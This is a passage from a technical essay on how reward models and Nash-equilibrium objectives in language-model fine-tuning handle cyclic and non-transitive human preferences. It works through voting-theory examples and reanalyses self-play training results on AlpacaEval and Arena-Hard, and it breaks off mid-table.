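*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) mentions an apparent exception, a 2025 result that reward learning respects majorities and Condorcet winners if a single evaluator labels each comparison. With one vote per pair, every observed win rate is 0 or 1, so a response that wins all its comparisons has the highest total and gets the highest reward. But the winner in the recorded votes may not be the population's winner. If a different annotator from the example's population judges each of the three pairs, A wins the recorded votes 36% of the time, B wins 40% of the time, and the votes form a cycle the other 24%. A network that averages over many similar prompts would move back towards the population's win rates,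 and so towards the Borda order.

The reversal between A and B can occur only if preferences violate strong stochastic transitivity, which here would require A to beat C every time, as B does. Whenever strong transitivity holds and A beats B, A does at least as well as B against every other response. A's win rate against any mixture of responses is then at least as high as B's, and the Borda order agrees with the majorities. Weak transitivity does not guarantee this. The reversal is also specific to the Bradley-Terry fit, because rewards of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C would match all three majority preferences.

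A strong penalty makes both objectives favour B. Suppose the reference model gives the three responses equally often. If the penalty weight $\tau$ is large, the Nash policy stays close to the reference model, so each response's win rate against the policy is close to its win rate against the reference model's responses, and ranking by these win rates gives the Borda order. With $\tau = 1$, the Nash policy gives B 37% of the time and A 36%. A becomes more frequent than B only when $\tau$ falls below about 0.43, and at 0.1 the policy gives A 64% of the time, B 31% and C 5%. The threshold would be different in real training, where a language model spreads its probability over far more than three responses, but a penalized Nash policy is not guaranteed to favour the Condorcet winner.

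### A true cycle

Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 60%. The Borda scores are 65% for A, 50% for C and 35% for B. A Bradley-Terry fit to balanced comparisons gives rewards of 0.42 for A, 0 for C and −0.42 for B. A policy that maximizes reward therefore always produces A, although most raters prefer C to A.

No single response can be the Nash policy, because each loses to another. Let the policy give the responses with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$. If one response won more than half its comparisons with this mixture, always giving that response would beat the policy. So none does, and since the policy wins exactly half the time against itself, every response that it uses must win exactly half the time too. Measured from one half, the win rates of A and B against the mixture are

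$$0.4\,b - 0.1\,c = 0, \qquad -0.4\,a + 0.1\,c = 0.$$

The first equation simplifies to $c = 4b$ and the second to $c = 4a$. Since the probabilities add up to one, A and B each have probability $\tfrac16$ and C has probability $\tfrac23$. C's win rate, $\tfrac12 + 0.1a - 0.1b$, is then also one half.

In a cycle of three responses, the Nash policy gives each one a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. C is the most frequent response because A beats B by the largest margin. Raters' near-unanimous preference for A over B therefore raises A's reward but lowers its share of the Nash policy.

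Annotators who each hold a consistent ranking could not produce this cycle, because its win rates add up to 2.1 and the mixture inequalities allow at most 2. Lowering A's win rate over B to 80% makes the cycle possible. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) gives a formula for the Nash policy in such populations. If shares $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$ of the annotators hold the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, and each share is below one half, the policy gives A, B and C with probabilities $1 - 2\alpha_3$, $1 - 2\alpha_1$ and $1 - 2\alpha_2$. For win rates of 80%, 60% and 60%, the shares are 40%, 20% and 40%, so the Nash policy gives A 20% of the time, B 20% and C 60%, while reward maximization still always gives A.

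The penalty reduces the difference between the two policies here as well. The table shows how often each policy gives each response in the 90/60/60 cycle when the reference model gives all three equally often.

| Objective and penalty weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximization, no penalty | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward maximization, 0.1 | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| Reward maximization, 0.4 | 68% | 8% | 24% |
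| Nash objective, 0.1 | 39% | 13% | 48% |
| Nash objective, no penalty | 17% | 17% | 67% |

It is fairer to compare the Nash objective at a weight of 0.1 with reward maximization at 0.4, and the two policies still differ in which response they give most often. Above a weight of about 0.16, however, the Nash policy also gives A most often. Pásztor and colleagues tried weights from 0.001 to 0.1 when fine-tuning a small language model, and the lowest weight worked best for every method. Liu and colleagues say that developers usually choose small weights.

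Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash policy is less sensitive than reward maximization to small changes in the population. In their example, three types of raters in nearly equal numbers have preferences that form a cycle, with each majority about two-thirds. If the first type is one percentage point below a third of the population, reward maximization always gives the first response, and if it is one point above, reward maximization always gives the second. The Nash policy's probabilities change by at most about two points and stay close to a third for each response.

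But the Nash policy can also change abruptly. If raters still prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 60% of the time, but prefer C to A only 51% of the time, the Nash policy gives A 20% of the time, B 2% and C 78%. If the preference for C over A drops to 49%, A is the Condorcet winner and the Nash policy gives A every time. Reward maximization gives A in both cases. Each objective is stable at some preference rates and unstable at others, and the Nash policy's unstable points include those where a cycle appears or disappears.

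### How the choice of comparisons changes the reward

The Borda result assumes that annotators compare all pairs equally often. Munos and colleagues prove a more general version for pairs of responses drawn from some policy $\pi$, such as the model that generated the training data. The fitted model then matches every response's win rate against $\pi$, so its rewards rank responses by that win rate. When the Bradley-Terry model is exactly true, the choice of $\pi$ does not matter, because the true rewards match every win rate. Otherwise, they prove that for any $\pi$, another sampling policy with the same set of possible responses leads to different rewards.

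In the 90/60/60 cycle, any of the three responses can come first, depending on which pairs are chosen. Pásztor and colleagues make this point by leaving out one pair at a time.

| Pairs that annotators compare | Fitted order |
|---|---|
| All three equally often | A, C, B |
| A–B and B–C | A, B, C |
| B–C and C–A | B, C, A |
| C–A and A–B | C, A, B |

Two pairs form no closed loop, so nothing in the data reveals that the prediction for the missing pair has the wrong winner.

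Less extreme differences in sampling can also change which response the fitted reward ranks first. If the sampling model gives A and B equally often, the fitted reward ranks A first when C makes up less than two-thirds of the responses, and B first when C makes up more. At exactly two-thirds, the data come from the Nash policy, so every response wins half its comparisons and the fitted rewards are all equal. A developer who repeatedly collected comparisons of the current model's responses, refitted the reward and trained the model a little further would therefore have no reason to move away from the Nash policy after reaching it. But this process might not reach it, since Munos and colleagues note that standard methods for solving games can oscillate around the equilibrium.

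The fitted reward can depend on which responses are compared even when the preferences contain no cycle. In the example with five annotators, it ranks the Condorcet winner A above B only if C makes up less than a fifth of the sampled responses. B beats the weak response C more reliably than A does, so including C more often in the training data raises B's reward relative to A's. Removing poor responses from the data could therefore change which good response has the highest reward, even if nobody's preferences changed.

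Pásztor and colleagues describe the Nash solution as independent of the dataset, which is true of the exact solution. But a preference model trained only on comparisons of A with B and B with C has to predict how C compares with A, as a reward model does, and its prediction may be wrong. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that a preference model trained on limited data can still depend on how the data were collected, though they expect it to depend on this less than a reward model does.

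### Which differences need a cycle

Liu and colleagues classify the possible outcomes for an unrestricted policy as the penalty shrinks to zero. The table adds the Borda result and applies when comparisons are balanced and there are no ties.

| Preferences among the responses | Reward maximization gives | The Nash policy gives |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry holds | The Condorcet winner | The Condorcet winner |
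| No cycle, but Bradley-Terry fails | The highest Borda score, perhaps not the Condorcet winner | The Condorcet winner |
| A cycle, but one response beats all others | The highest Borda score, perhaps not the Condorcet winner | The Condorcet winner |
| A cycle, and no response beats all others | The highest Borda score | A mixture of at least three responses |

The Nash policy mixes responses only in the last row, and this is the only difference that requires a cycle. The cycle must also include the best responses, and even then the policy may leave out some of the responses in it. Liu and colleagues give an example in which four responses form a single cycle. The Nash policy gives three of them a third of the time each and never gives the fourth, which wins only four-ninths of its comparisons with that mixture.

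The other differences can occur with transitive preferences, and a developer could address them without a model that represents cycles. In the gamble with a reward of 20, the rewards are correct and the problem comes from averaging them. A developer could keep the Bradley-Terry reward, convert reward differences into win rates with $\sigma$, and train the policy to win comparisons, which is the Nash objective with an ordinary reward model. When a Condorcet winner exists but another response has the highest Borda score, a scalar reward could still rank the Condorcet winner first if the developer fitted it differently or chose different comparisons.

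Cycles among the best responses are probably uncommon in practice where annotators broadly agree, whereas every developer trains a network with limited capacity and nearly all use a penalty. The Bradley-Terry model also fails for votes on closely related chatbots, though the correction Bakshi and colleagues propose doesn't change the predicted winners. Measuring how often cycles occur would require repeated human votes, which would also show how often the response with the highest Borda score loses a majority vote to another response.

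## Whether the Nash policy is the right response to a cycle

If the best responses to a prompt form a cycle, then for each of them there is another that most raters prefer. Reward maximization still picks one, while the Nash policy mixes them. Proponents defend the mixture with guarantees about majority preferences, so their case depends largely on whether fine-tuning should follow majorities.

### What the Nash policy guarantees

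Without a penalty, the Nash policy is what voting theorists call the maximal lottery. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that this still holds when some annotators have no preference between two responses, as long as each of these annotators counts as half a vote for each response. The data will reflect this if they choose at random.

The maximal lottery always exists and picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. Adding near-copies of one response also doesn't change the probabilities of the others, which matters because a language model can phrase the same answer in many ways. *Jackpot!* also cites a 2020 theorem by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic voting rule that satisfies the main conditions of Arrow's impossibility theorem. Kenneth Arrow had proved in 1950 that no ordinary voting rule can satisfy them all. These guarantees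 hold for the unpenalized solution, and the usual penalty weakens them.

The maximal lottery is also Smith consistent: it only uses responses from the top tier, which voting theorists call the Smith set. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, ask how much of this depends on using win rates as the payoffs. They replace each win rate $t$ with $\Psi(t)$ and prove that, if $\Psi$ is continuous at one half and there are no ties, the solution is Smith consistent exactly when

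$$\Psi(t) + \Psi(1-t) = 2\Psi(\tfrac12) \quad\text{and}\quad \Psi(t) < \Psi(\tfrac12) \text{ for } t < \tfrac12.$$

The payoffs may exaggerate or shrink a majority, but they must keep its direction and treat the two responses symmetrically. Log-odds payoffs meet both conditions. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they turn the game into reward maximization, so the log-odds game extends reward maximization to cyclic preferences. Shi and colleagues warn that several preference models in use, including the one Munos and colleagues trained, don't guarantee this symmetry.

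Smith consistency limits which responses the policy may use, but not how often it uses them. In the earlier 80/60/60 cycle, the Nash policy gives A, B and C 20%, 20% and 60% of the time. With log-odds as payoffs, the solution gives them about 18%, 18% and 63%. If the payoff depends only on which response the majority prefers, each gets a third. All three games are Smith consistent, so that property is no reason to prefer one set of probabilities to another.

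### A bare majority against broad approval

In the earlier example with five annotators, the Nash policy always gives A, the Condorcet winner, although two annotators rank it last. Reward maximization gives B, the Borda winner, which is everyone's first or second choice. A developer who wants to avoid serving anyone badly could reasonably prefer B.

Defenders of the Condorcet winner can reply that B's lead depends on C, a response that all five annotators rank below B. *Jackpot!* shows this with the same pattern of votes over colours. The researchers used 2,048 simulated choices to fine-tune copies of Google's small Gemma 2 2B model to name a favourite colour. Blue beat red by three votes to two, but the reward-trained model almost always said red. When they removed green, the reward-trained model switched to blue, while a model trained by self-play said blue with or without green. The developer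 happens to sample some responses and not others for a preference dataset, so an advantage that comes from a third response is weak evidence that people like B more.

The reply is less convincing in the 80/60/60 cycle, where annotators place the three responses as follows.

| Response | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked last | Share of the Nash policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
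| B | 20% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| C | 40% | 20% | 40% | 60% |

If annotators all agree on how much a first, second and last choice are worth, A does better than C on average, whatever those values are. The Nash policy still gives C three times as often as A, because 60% of annotators prefer C to A. This gives the policy a better worst case. Always giving A would lose to C by 60 to 40, whereas the Nash policy never does worse than an even split.

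Neither rule measures how much people dislike a response. *Distributional Preference Learning* gives the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. These users mildly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, but the omission seriously harms the poorer minority. With only two kinds of answer, Borda and Condorcet pick the same winner, the one that leaves out the grant. The paper shows that regression on numerical ratings would recover the average utility. Strong dislike is therefore a reason to collect information other than pairwise choices, but it does little to decide between Borda and Condorcet.

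### Random answers and individual users

Suppose Anna's, Ben's and Carla's groups are equally large, so their rankings form an even cycle. A policy that always outputs A gives a third of users their favourite, a third their second choice and a third their last. The Nash policy gives every user an equal chance of each on every request, so the average user is no better off. But the same people no longer get their last choice every time, which is the benefit Swamy and colleagues claim for it. How much this matters depends on whether a fixed policy would favour the same group across prompts.

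Pásztor and colleagues object that randomness is a drawback in applications that need consistent answers. A user can ask again but may get the same unwanted answer. A model that knew each user's group could give them their favourite answer on the first try. A model trained on the Nash objective can do this only if the prompt reveals something about the user, because the objective pools the preferences of all raters.

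Unlike a voter, a language model can also write an answer that sets out all three views. If most raters prefer that answer to each of the others, it is a Condorcet winner and the Nash policy will give it. How often raters would prefer it is an empirical question, and they might not when the prompt asks for a single recommendation.

### Cycles that come from noise or bias

If a cycle is a measurement error, a policy that spreads its answers over the cycle is optimizing for the error. Suppose A really beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% and A beats C 55%, but the preference model estimates A's win rate against C at 45%. The Nash policy for these estimates gives A, B and C 40%, 20% and 40% of the time. A Bradley-Terry reward fitted to the same estimates still ranks A first, because it scores A on all its comparisons. The loss from using the Nash policy is small, however, since always giving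 A would beat it only 54% of the time.

The conditions Shi and colleagues prove are a partial answer. Their proof of Smith consistency uses only the symmetry of the payoffs and the direction of each majority, so errors of any size are harmless as long as every majority stays on the right side of one half. But this protection is weakest for close majorities, where most false cycles occur.

Bias can do more damage than noise because collecting more votes doesn't remove it. A judge that favours whichever answer it sees first can turn a clear ranking of three answers into a cycle with equal margins, and the Nash policy then gives the worst answer a third of the time. A scalar reward does no better, since it scores all three answers the same. Showing the judge each pair in both orders fixes this for both objectives, so repairing the comparisons helps more here than changing the objective. When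 Yu and colleagues removed cyclic verdicts from a judge's training data, its agreement with people did not fall.

### Equilibrium weights and population shares

Liu and colleagues describe the Nash policy's mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences. The policy preserves them only when there is no Condorcet winner, and even then its probabilities need not match the size of each group. In the 80/60/60 cycle, equally many annotators rank A and C first, but the policy gives C far more often.

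The Nash policy can also make a response less likely when annotators rank it higher. Suppose 20% of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, 20% rank them B, A, C, 20% rank them B, C, A and 40% rank them C, A, B. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, so the Nash policy gives each response a third of the time. If the annotators who rank B, A, C now decide that A is better than B, the population becomes the 80/60/60 one. A has risen in some rankings and fallen in none, but its probability drops from 33% to 20%. This violates what voting theorists call monotonicity, which Kim and colleagues list among the axioms that maximal lotteries violate and the Borda rule satisfies.

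Preference matching is a different standard. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, the preference-matching policy gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{r}$, so if 51% of people prefer one of two responses, the policy gives that response 51% of the time. Shi and colleagues prove that game-theoretic training cannot reliably reach this target when the payoff for a pair is a smooth function of the ratio of the two target probabilities and every response earns the same constant against itself. No single payoff function of this kind makes the target the unique solution for every target and every number of responses. A payoff that also depends on the number of possible responses can, but nobody knows that number for a language model.

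The theorem covers games without a penalty, and adding a penalty for departing from the reference model changes the result. If payoffs are log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, a response's expected payoff is its own reward minus the opponent's average reward. That average is the same for every response, so the equilibrium is the policy that reward maximization gives under the same penalty, which is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{r/\tau}$. If the reference model gave all responses equal probability, a penalty weight of $\tau = 1$ would produce exact preference matching. Real reference models strongly favour some responses, so the trained policy would combine people's preferences with the reference model's probabilities.

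Preference matching is a sensible goal for questions of taste but a poor one for questions with a right answer. If 20% of annotators choose a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, the preference-matching policy will give that answer 20% of the time, while the Nash policy will always give the right one.

### Population-proportional alignment

Kim and colleagues agree that a scalar reward handles cycles badly, but they want a response's probability to reflect how many people rank it first. The simplest rule that does this, random dictatorship, picks an annotator at random and gives that person's favourite response. Pairwise votes aren't enough to implement this rule, because different shares of first choices can produce the same votes. If half the annotators rank the responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. Every pair also splits evenly if half rank them B, A,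 C and half rank them C, A, B, but then nobody ranks A first.

But pairwise votes do limit the shares. Anyone whose favourite is response $i$ votes for it in every comparison, so the share of such people can't exceed the response's worst win rate, $u_i$. Their rule gives each response in proportion to this limit:

$$\pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}.$$

In the 80/60/60 cycle, the worst win rates of A, B and C are 40%, 20% and 40%, so the policy matches the population. In general, each response gets at least its share of first choices divided by $\sum_j u_j$, where $u_j$ is the worst win rate of response $j$. This guarantee weakens as the number of good responses grows. With 20 evenly matched responses, every $u_j$ is one half, the sum is 10, and a response might get only a tenth of its share. There is a proof that, with $M$ responses, no rule based on pairwise votes can guarantee for every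 population that each response gets more than $2/M$ of its share. This is a serious limitation for open-ended text.

The rule is monotonic, proportional and partly protected against strategic voting. A group with share $w$ can't raise its favourite's probability above $(1+w)/2$ by misreporting its preferences, so a 20% group can reach at most 60%. But the rule doesn't always choose the Condorcet winner. No proportional rule can, because when people split 51% to 49% between two responses, always choosing the Condorcet winner leaves the 49% with nothing. Kim and colleagues let developers choose a compromise by multiplying each $u_i$ by $e^{\beta u_i}$. As $\beta$ grows, the policy concentrates on the response with the best worst-case win rate, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one.

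In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, reward maximization beat a randomly chosen film 77.8% of the time, the Nash policy 77.1% and the proportional rule 59.9%. Proportionality therefore lowered the win rate by about 18 points, whereas the choice between reward maximization and the Nash policy hardly affected it. The proportional rule gave every film a probability equal to at least 49% of the share of people who ranked it first, while the other two gave some people's favourites no probability. A group that misreported its preferences could raise its favourite's probability by an average of 6.1 percentage points under reward maximization and 1.2 points under the Nash policy.

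### Answering in sequence

Pásztor and colleagues keep the game but have the players move in turn, which makes it a Stackelberg game. A leader answers the prompt, and a follower sees the answer and tries to write one that raters prefer. Without a penalty, the leader has no reason to randomize, because the follower sees the answer before replying. The leader's best choice is the response with the highest worst-case win rate. The rule of Kim and colleagues also approaches this choice as $\beta$ grows.

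This makes the first answer consistent and still gives the Condorcet winner when there is one. Unlike the Nash policy, it can lose by majority, since the first answer in a cycle loses to the follower's reply. It also gives up Smith consistency. Suppose Anna's, Ben's and Carla's groups are equally large, and 49% of each group rank a fourth response, D, first while the other 51% rank it last. D loses to each of the others by 51 to 49, but each of the others loses to some response by two to one. The leader therefore gives D, which the Nash policy never does. The table compares the rules without a penalty.

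| Rule | 60% rank ABC, 40% BCA | 40% rank ABC, 20% BCA, 40% CAB | Even cycle of A, B and C, plus D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximization | B | A | A, B or C (equal rewards) |
| Nash policy | A | A 20%, B 20%, C 60% | A, B and C a third each |
| Population-proportional | A 60%, B 40% | A 40%, B 20%, C 40% | A, B and C 22% each, D 33% |
| Stackelberg leader | A | A or C (tied) | D |

The main advantage of the sequential game is the follower. In the even cycle without D, the follower answers A with C, C with B and B with A, so a user who keeps asking sees all three responses in three attempts. The user's chance of finding their favourite is 67% within two attempts and 100% within three, compared with 56% and 70% under the Nash policy. This advantage comes from not repeating a response, so a policy that drew from the Nash mixture without repeats would do equally well.

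When Pásztor and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model this way, the preference model used in training preferred the second answer to the first 60.5% of the time. The follower therefore learned to improve on answers, but it gets no feedback from the user, so it can't learn which improvement a particular person wants.

### Modelling hidden differences between annotators

*Distributional Preference Learning* treats the problem as missing information. Its term for anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't an input to the reward model is hidden context. This could be who the annotator is, which criterion they were told to apply, or a passing mood. If $z$ stands for the hidden context and $u(y,z)$ for the value of response $y$ in that context, the recorded preference probability is

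$$P(y \succ y') = \Pr_z\big[u(y,z) > u(y',z)\big],$$

with ties counting as half. Within each context the preferences are transitive, but the average over contexts can be cyclic, as with Anna, Ben and Carla.

The proposed method estimates a distribution of scores for each response instead of one number. A wide distribution is a sign that annotators may disagree for reasons missing from the model's input. On a dataset that combined votes for helpful answers with votes for harmless ones, the method detected the conflict without labels. Penalizing responses with uncertain scores also made the reward model much less likely to prefer answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into harmful replies.

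Using a separate score distribution for each response lets the developer avoid responses that some people strongly dislike, which none of the voting rules offers directly. But it guarantees nothing about majorities, because the developer still has to decide how to turn the distributions into a choice. It may also fail to represent the cycle. If the scores of two responses are independent and normally distributed, the one with the higher mean always wins the majority, so no cycle is possible. Independent scores with other distributions can form cycles, as the nontransitive dice show. But Anna, Ben and Carla's cycle depends on how each person ranks the responses against one another, which separate distributions don't record.

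To check whether a cycle disappears within groups of similar annotators, a developer needs to know which votes came from the same person, but developers usually pool votes anonymously. If the cycle does disappear, each group has its own Condorcet winner, and a model that can tell the groups apart has no cycle to resolve.

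## What training experiments show

If intransitive preferences are a good reason to train for the Nash objective, training that can use preference cycles should produce better models than otherwise identical training that cannot. Very few experiments isolate this difference. Most compare whole game-theoretic methods with whole reward-based ones, which changes the preference model, the training signal and sometimes the training data at once.

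### The comparison that would settle the question

Developers choose separately whether to model preferences with a scalar reward or a model that can represent cycles, and whether to train the policy to maximize a fixed reward or to play against its current version. These choices give four kinds of training run.

| | Reward maximization | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward | The standard method | A game without cycles |
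| Cyclic preference model | Reward is the average score against a fixed set of responses | The game that the case from cycles recommends |

The bottom-left run is possible because a model that scores pairs gives each response a single number once the opponents are fixed. If preference cycles are what make self-play worthwhile, it should improve on reward maximization by more in the bottom row than in the top row.

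Everything else has to stay the same, including the starting model, the prompts, the number of updates and how far the policy moves from its reference model. The answers should also be equally long, because nearly all the published results come from LLM judges, which tend to favour longer answers.

The founding papers did not attempt this comparison. Munos and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to summarize text and presented the results as a demonstration that their approach works. Their baseline used a scalar reward and their Nash runs used a pairwise preference model, so a difference in results could come from either the preference model or the training algorithm. Swamy and colleagues trained simulated agents on control tasks, some with intransitive preferences. They report that self-play learned faster than methods that first fit a reward model and that it coped with the intransitive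 preferences. These results support the algorithm, but the researchers built those preferences into the tasks.

### How the self-play runs work

The closest thing to the full comparison comes from two papers that use self-play preference optimization (SPPO), a method from 2024. Like the method of Swamy and colleagues, it scores responses by how often they beat others from the current model. In each round, training raises the probability of responses that win more than half the time and lowers the rest, and the next round starts with new responses from the updated model. With exact training, each round would give

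$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)$ is the win rate of $y$ against the current policy.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* introduces a variant, general preference optimization, that replaces the win rate with the average log-odds of winning. With a cyclic model, this is the log-odds game that Shi and colleagues analysed. With a Bradley-Terry reward, it becomes reward maximization, because the opponent's average reward cancels out. After $T$ rounds,

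$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(T\, r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $\beta$ is the inverse of the step size. This is the solution of penalized reward maximization with a weight of $\beta/T$ and the starting model as the reference. The paper does not draw attention to this, but it means that its experiments fill both cells of the scalar row as well as the cyclic self-play cell.

### A cyclic model in place of the scalar reward

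*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* trains Llama 3 8B Instruct for three rounds with each combination of preference model and training signal, using preference models built on Gemma 2B or Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4 Turbo then judges the trained models' answers to the AlpacaEval prompts against a fixed set of reference answers, also from GPT-4 Turbo.

AlpacaEval's raw win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the trained model's answer. Its length-controlled win rate uses a regression to estimate what that share would be if the two answers were equally long. The table gives both rates after the third round, with the Bradley-Terry result before the general preference model's.

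| Base of preference model | Training signal | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Win rates | 42.12 → 45.61 | 40.01 → 36.06 | 2,136 → 2,498 |
| Gemma 2B | Log-odds | 44.20 → 48.25 | 42.21 → 37.74 | 2,151 → 2,582 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Win rates | 40.92 → 41.64 | 42.55 → 39.45 | 1,948 → 2,385 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Log-odds | 38.56 → 41.54 | 40.37 → 38.98 | 1,969 → 3,249 |

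In all four comparisons, the cyclic model raised the raw win rate but lowered the length-controlled win rate. Its answers were 17% to 65% longer. Over all three rounds, it had the higher raw win rate in all 12 comparisons but the higher length-controlled win rate in only two. The paper highlights the raw win rates and concludes that the cyclic model improves fine-tuning.

Neither the raw nor the length-controlled win rate is clearly the right measure. The length control is a statistical adjustment that removes a real improvement if people want the extra detail in longer answers, but a judge that favours length for its own sake would produce the same pattern. Some policies ended up with similar lengths, which allows a rough check. With the Gemma reward and win rates as the signal, the Bradley-Terry policy after three rounds had an average length of 2,136 and a raw win rate of 42.1%. The cyclic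 model's policy after two rounds was longer (2,301) and had a lower raw win rate (40.8%). This favours the scalar reward, though its policy had an extra round of training. A cleaner experiment would penalize length during training so that both policies produce answers of the same length after the same number of rounds.

The timing of the raw gains is also evidence against cycles as their cause. The average raw gain over the Bradley-Terry reward was 2.9 points after the first round and 2.8 points after the third. In the first round, every response competes against samples from the starting model, which is a fixed opponent. A cyclic model then gives each response a single score, and a scalar reward could give the same scores. The cyclic model can still do better in that round if its scores are better, but not because training is adapting to a cycle.

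Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison with an 8B Llama starting model, win rates as the signal and GPT-4o mini as the judge. After three rounds, the general preference model beat the Bradley-Terry reward on length-controlled win rate by 0.2 points with a Gemma 2B preference model and by 0.6 points with Llama 3.1 8B. Its answers were 6% and 2% longer, respectively. With 805 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 40% is about 1.7 points if each prompt counts as a win or a loss. Comparing two policies on the same prompts cancels some of that error, but these differences are still too small to mean much. The general preference model did not repeat its large loss on length-controlled win rate from the earlier experiment, but it showed no clear gain either.

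### Self-play without cycles

Most of the improvement in these experiments came from self-play with a Bradley-Terry reward, which cannot represent cyclic preferences. Three rounds raised the length-controlled win rate by 17 and 19 points in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* and by about 7 points in both of Huang and colleagues' runs.

Cycles cannot explain these gains, because training on a fitted scalar reward uses only the reward's predictions, which contain no cycles, and not the original votes. For the same reason, self-play may outperform ordinary reward maximization when both use the same Bradley-Terry reward, but not by handling cycles better.

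Fresh samples are one remaining explanation for self-play's results. Standard methods such as DPO often learn from a fixed dataset of responses, many written by other models. Self-play compares the current model's own responses, so it corrects mistakes the model still makes. But fresh samples don't require a game-theoretic method, since a developer can collect new responses in each round and train on them with DPO or any other reward-based method.

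Repeated updates can also raise win rates under pure reward maximization. With the Gemma Bradley-Terry reward and log-odds as the signal, the length-controlled win rate rose from 34.0% after one round to 38.9% after two and 42.2% after three. Part of that rise probably comes from moving further from the starting model, since each additional round has the same effect as weakening the penalty for doing so. A single round of reward maximization with a smaller penalty would be a useful comparison.

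The third explanation is that win rates are bounded, which limits how far an error in the reward can move the policy, as in the earlier example of an answer with a 20-point lead.

The results with the larger Bradley-Terry reward fit this explanation. Training on log-odds peaked at a length-controlled win rate of 41.8% in the second round and fell to 40.4% in the third, while training on win rates kept improving, from 39.8% to 42.6%. But with the smaller reward, log-odds were ahead by 2.2 points after three rounds. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* reports that the log-odds version consistently outperforms SPPO, although with the larger reward this is true only in the first two rounds. Log-odds produce larger steps than win rates at the same nominal step size, so the two signals may mostly differ in how quickly they move the policy.

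In the scalar row, after three rounds, self-play on win rates trailed reward maximization by 2.2 points with one reward and led by 2.2 points with the other. Taken at face value, these results favor neither method.

### The hybrid model and its schedule

The highest scores come from the hybrid reward-cyclic model of Huang and colleagues, which adds a scalar reward to a cyclic term. They used it with both ordinary SPPO and a dynamic version that changes the weights of the two terms between rounds. They tested on AlpacaEval and on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts on which GPT-4 Turbo compares the answers with those of an early GPT-4. The table gives length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval and raw win rates for Arena-Hard, both after the third round.

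| Preference model and training | AlpacaEval, Gemma 2B | Arena-Hard, Gemma 2B | AlpacaEval, Llama 3.1 8B | Arena-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 33.13 | 29.9 | 33.13 | 29.9 |
| Bradley-Terry, SPPO | 40.08 | 40.9 | 40.56 | 43.7 |
| General preference model, SPPO | 40.25 | 42.1 | 41.14 | 41.2 |
| Hybrid model, SPPO | 43.00 | 43.6 | 40.62 | 44.6 |
| Hybrid model, dynamic SPPO | 44.75 | 46.8 | 41.90 | 44.7 |

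The comparison is fair under ordinary SPPO because only the preference model changes. Replacing the Bradley-Terry reward with the hybrid preference model raised the AlpacaEval score by 2.9 points when the preference model was small and by 0.06 when it was large. The gain with the small model is the best evidence so far that a preference model with a cyclic part can improve fine-tuning. The policy trained with the small hybrid model also wrote longer answers than the Bradley-Terry policy (2,191 against 2,049), though the length control should remove most of the effect of length on the score.

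The methods scored similarly on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades two-turn conversations out of ten. After the third round, the hybrid model with dynamic SPPO scored 8.24 with the small preference model and 7.86 with the large one. The Bradley-Terry reward gave scores of 8.08 and 7.99, respectively, and the starting model scored 8.07.

Dynamic SPPO produced the headline figures of 44.75% and 46.8%, and its schedule makes them hard to credit to cycles. In round $t$, the score that decides each comparison is

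$$s_t = \Big(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt t}\Big)\, s_{\text{scalar}} + \Big(1 - \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt t}\Big)\, s_{\text{cyclic}}.$$

Huang and colleagues set $\lambda = 1$, which doubles the weight of the scalar part in the first round and gives the cyclic part a weight of zero. The cyclic weight rises to 0.29 in the second round and 0.42 in the third. Their convergence theorem guarantees that the average policy approaches the equilibrium of the full preference model over many rounds, but the experiments stopped after three, and the cyclic part would not reach 90% of its trained weight until the hundredth.

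The first round therefore tests the method without a cyclic component. With the small preference model, it gave a length-controlled win rate of 40.3%, compared with 37.4% after one round with the Bradley-Terry reward. So about 3 points of the final 4.7-point lead existed before training had used the cyclic part. Two other things could explain this early lead. The hybrid model's scalar part may be a better reward because training it alongside the vectors helped the network to learn. Or doubling the scalar part may have helped by making the predictions sharper, turning a predicted win rate of 70%, for example, into 84%. Huang and colleagues do not report a run that applies the same multipliers to an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward, which would separate these explanations.

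Another experiment varied $\lambda$ with the large preference model. The results are presented as support for starting with the scalar part and gradually adding the cyclic part, but the extreme settings are more informative. The table gives the weights of both parts in the first and third rounds. The Bradley-Terry reward scored 40.56% with the same setup.

| $\lambda$ | Scalar and cyclic weights, round 1 | Scalar and cyclic weights, round 3 | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
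|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 and 3 | −0.15 and 2.15 | 37.27 |
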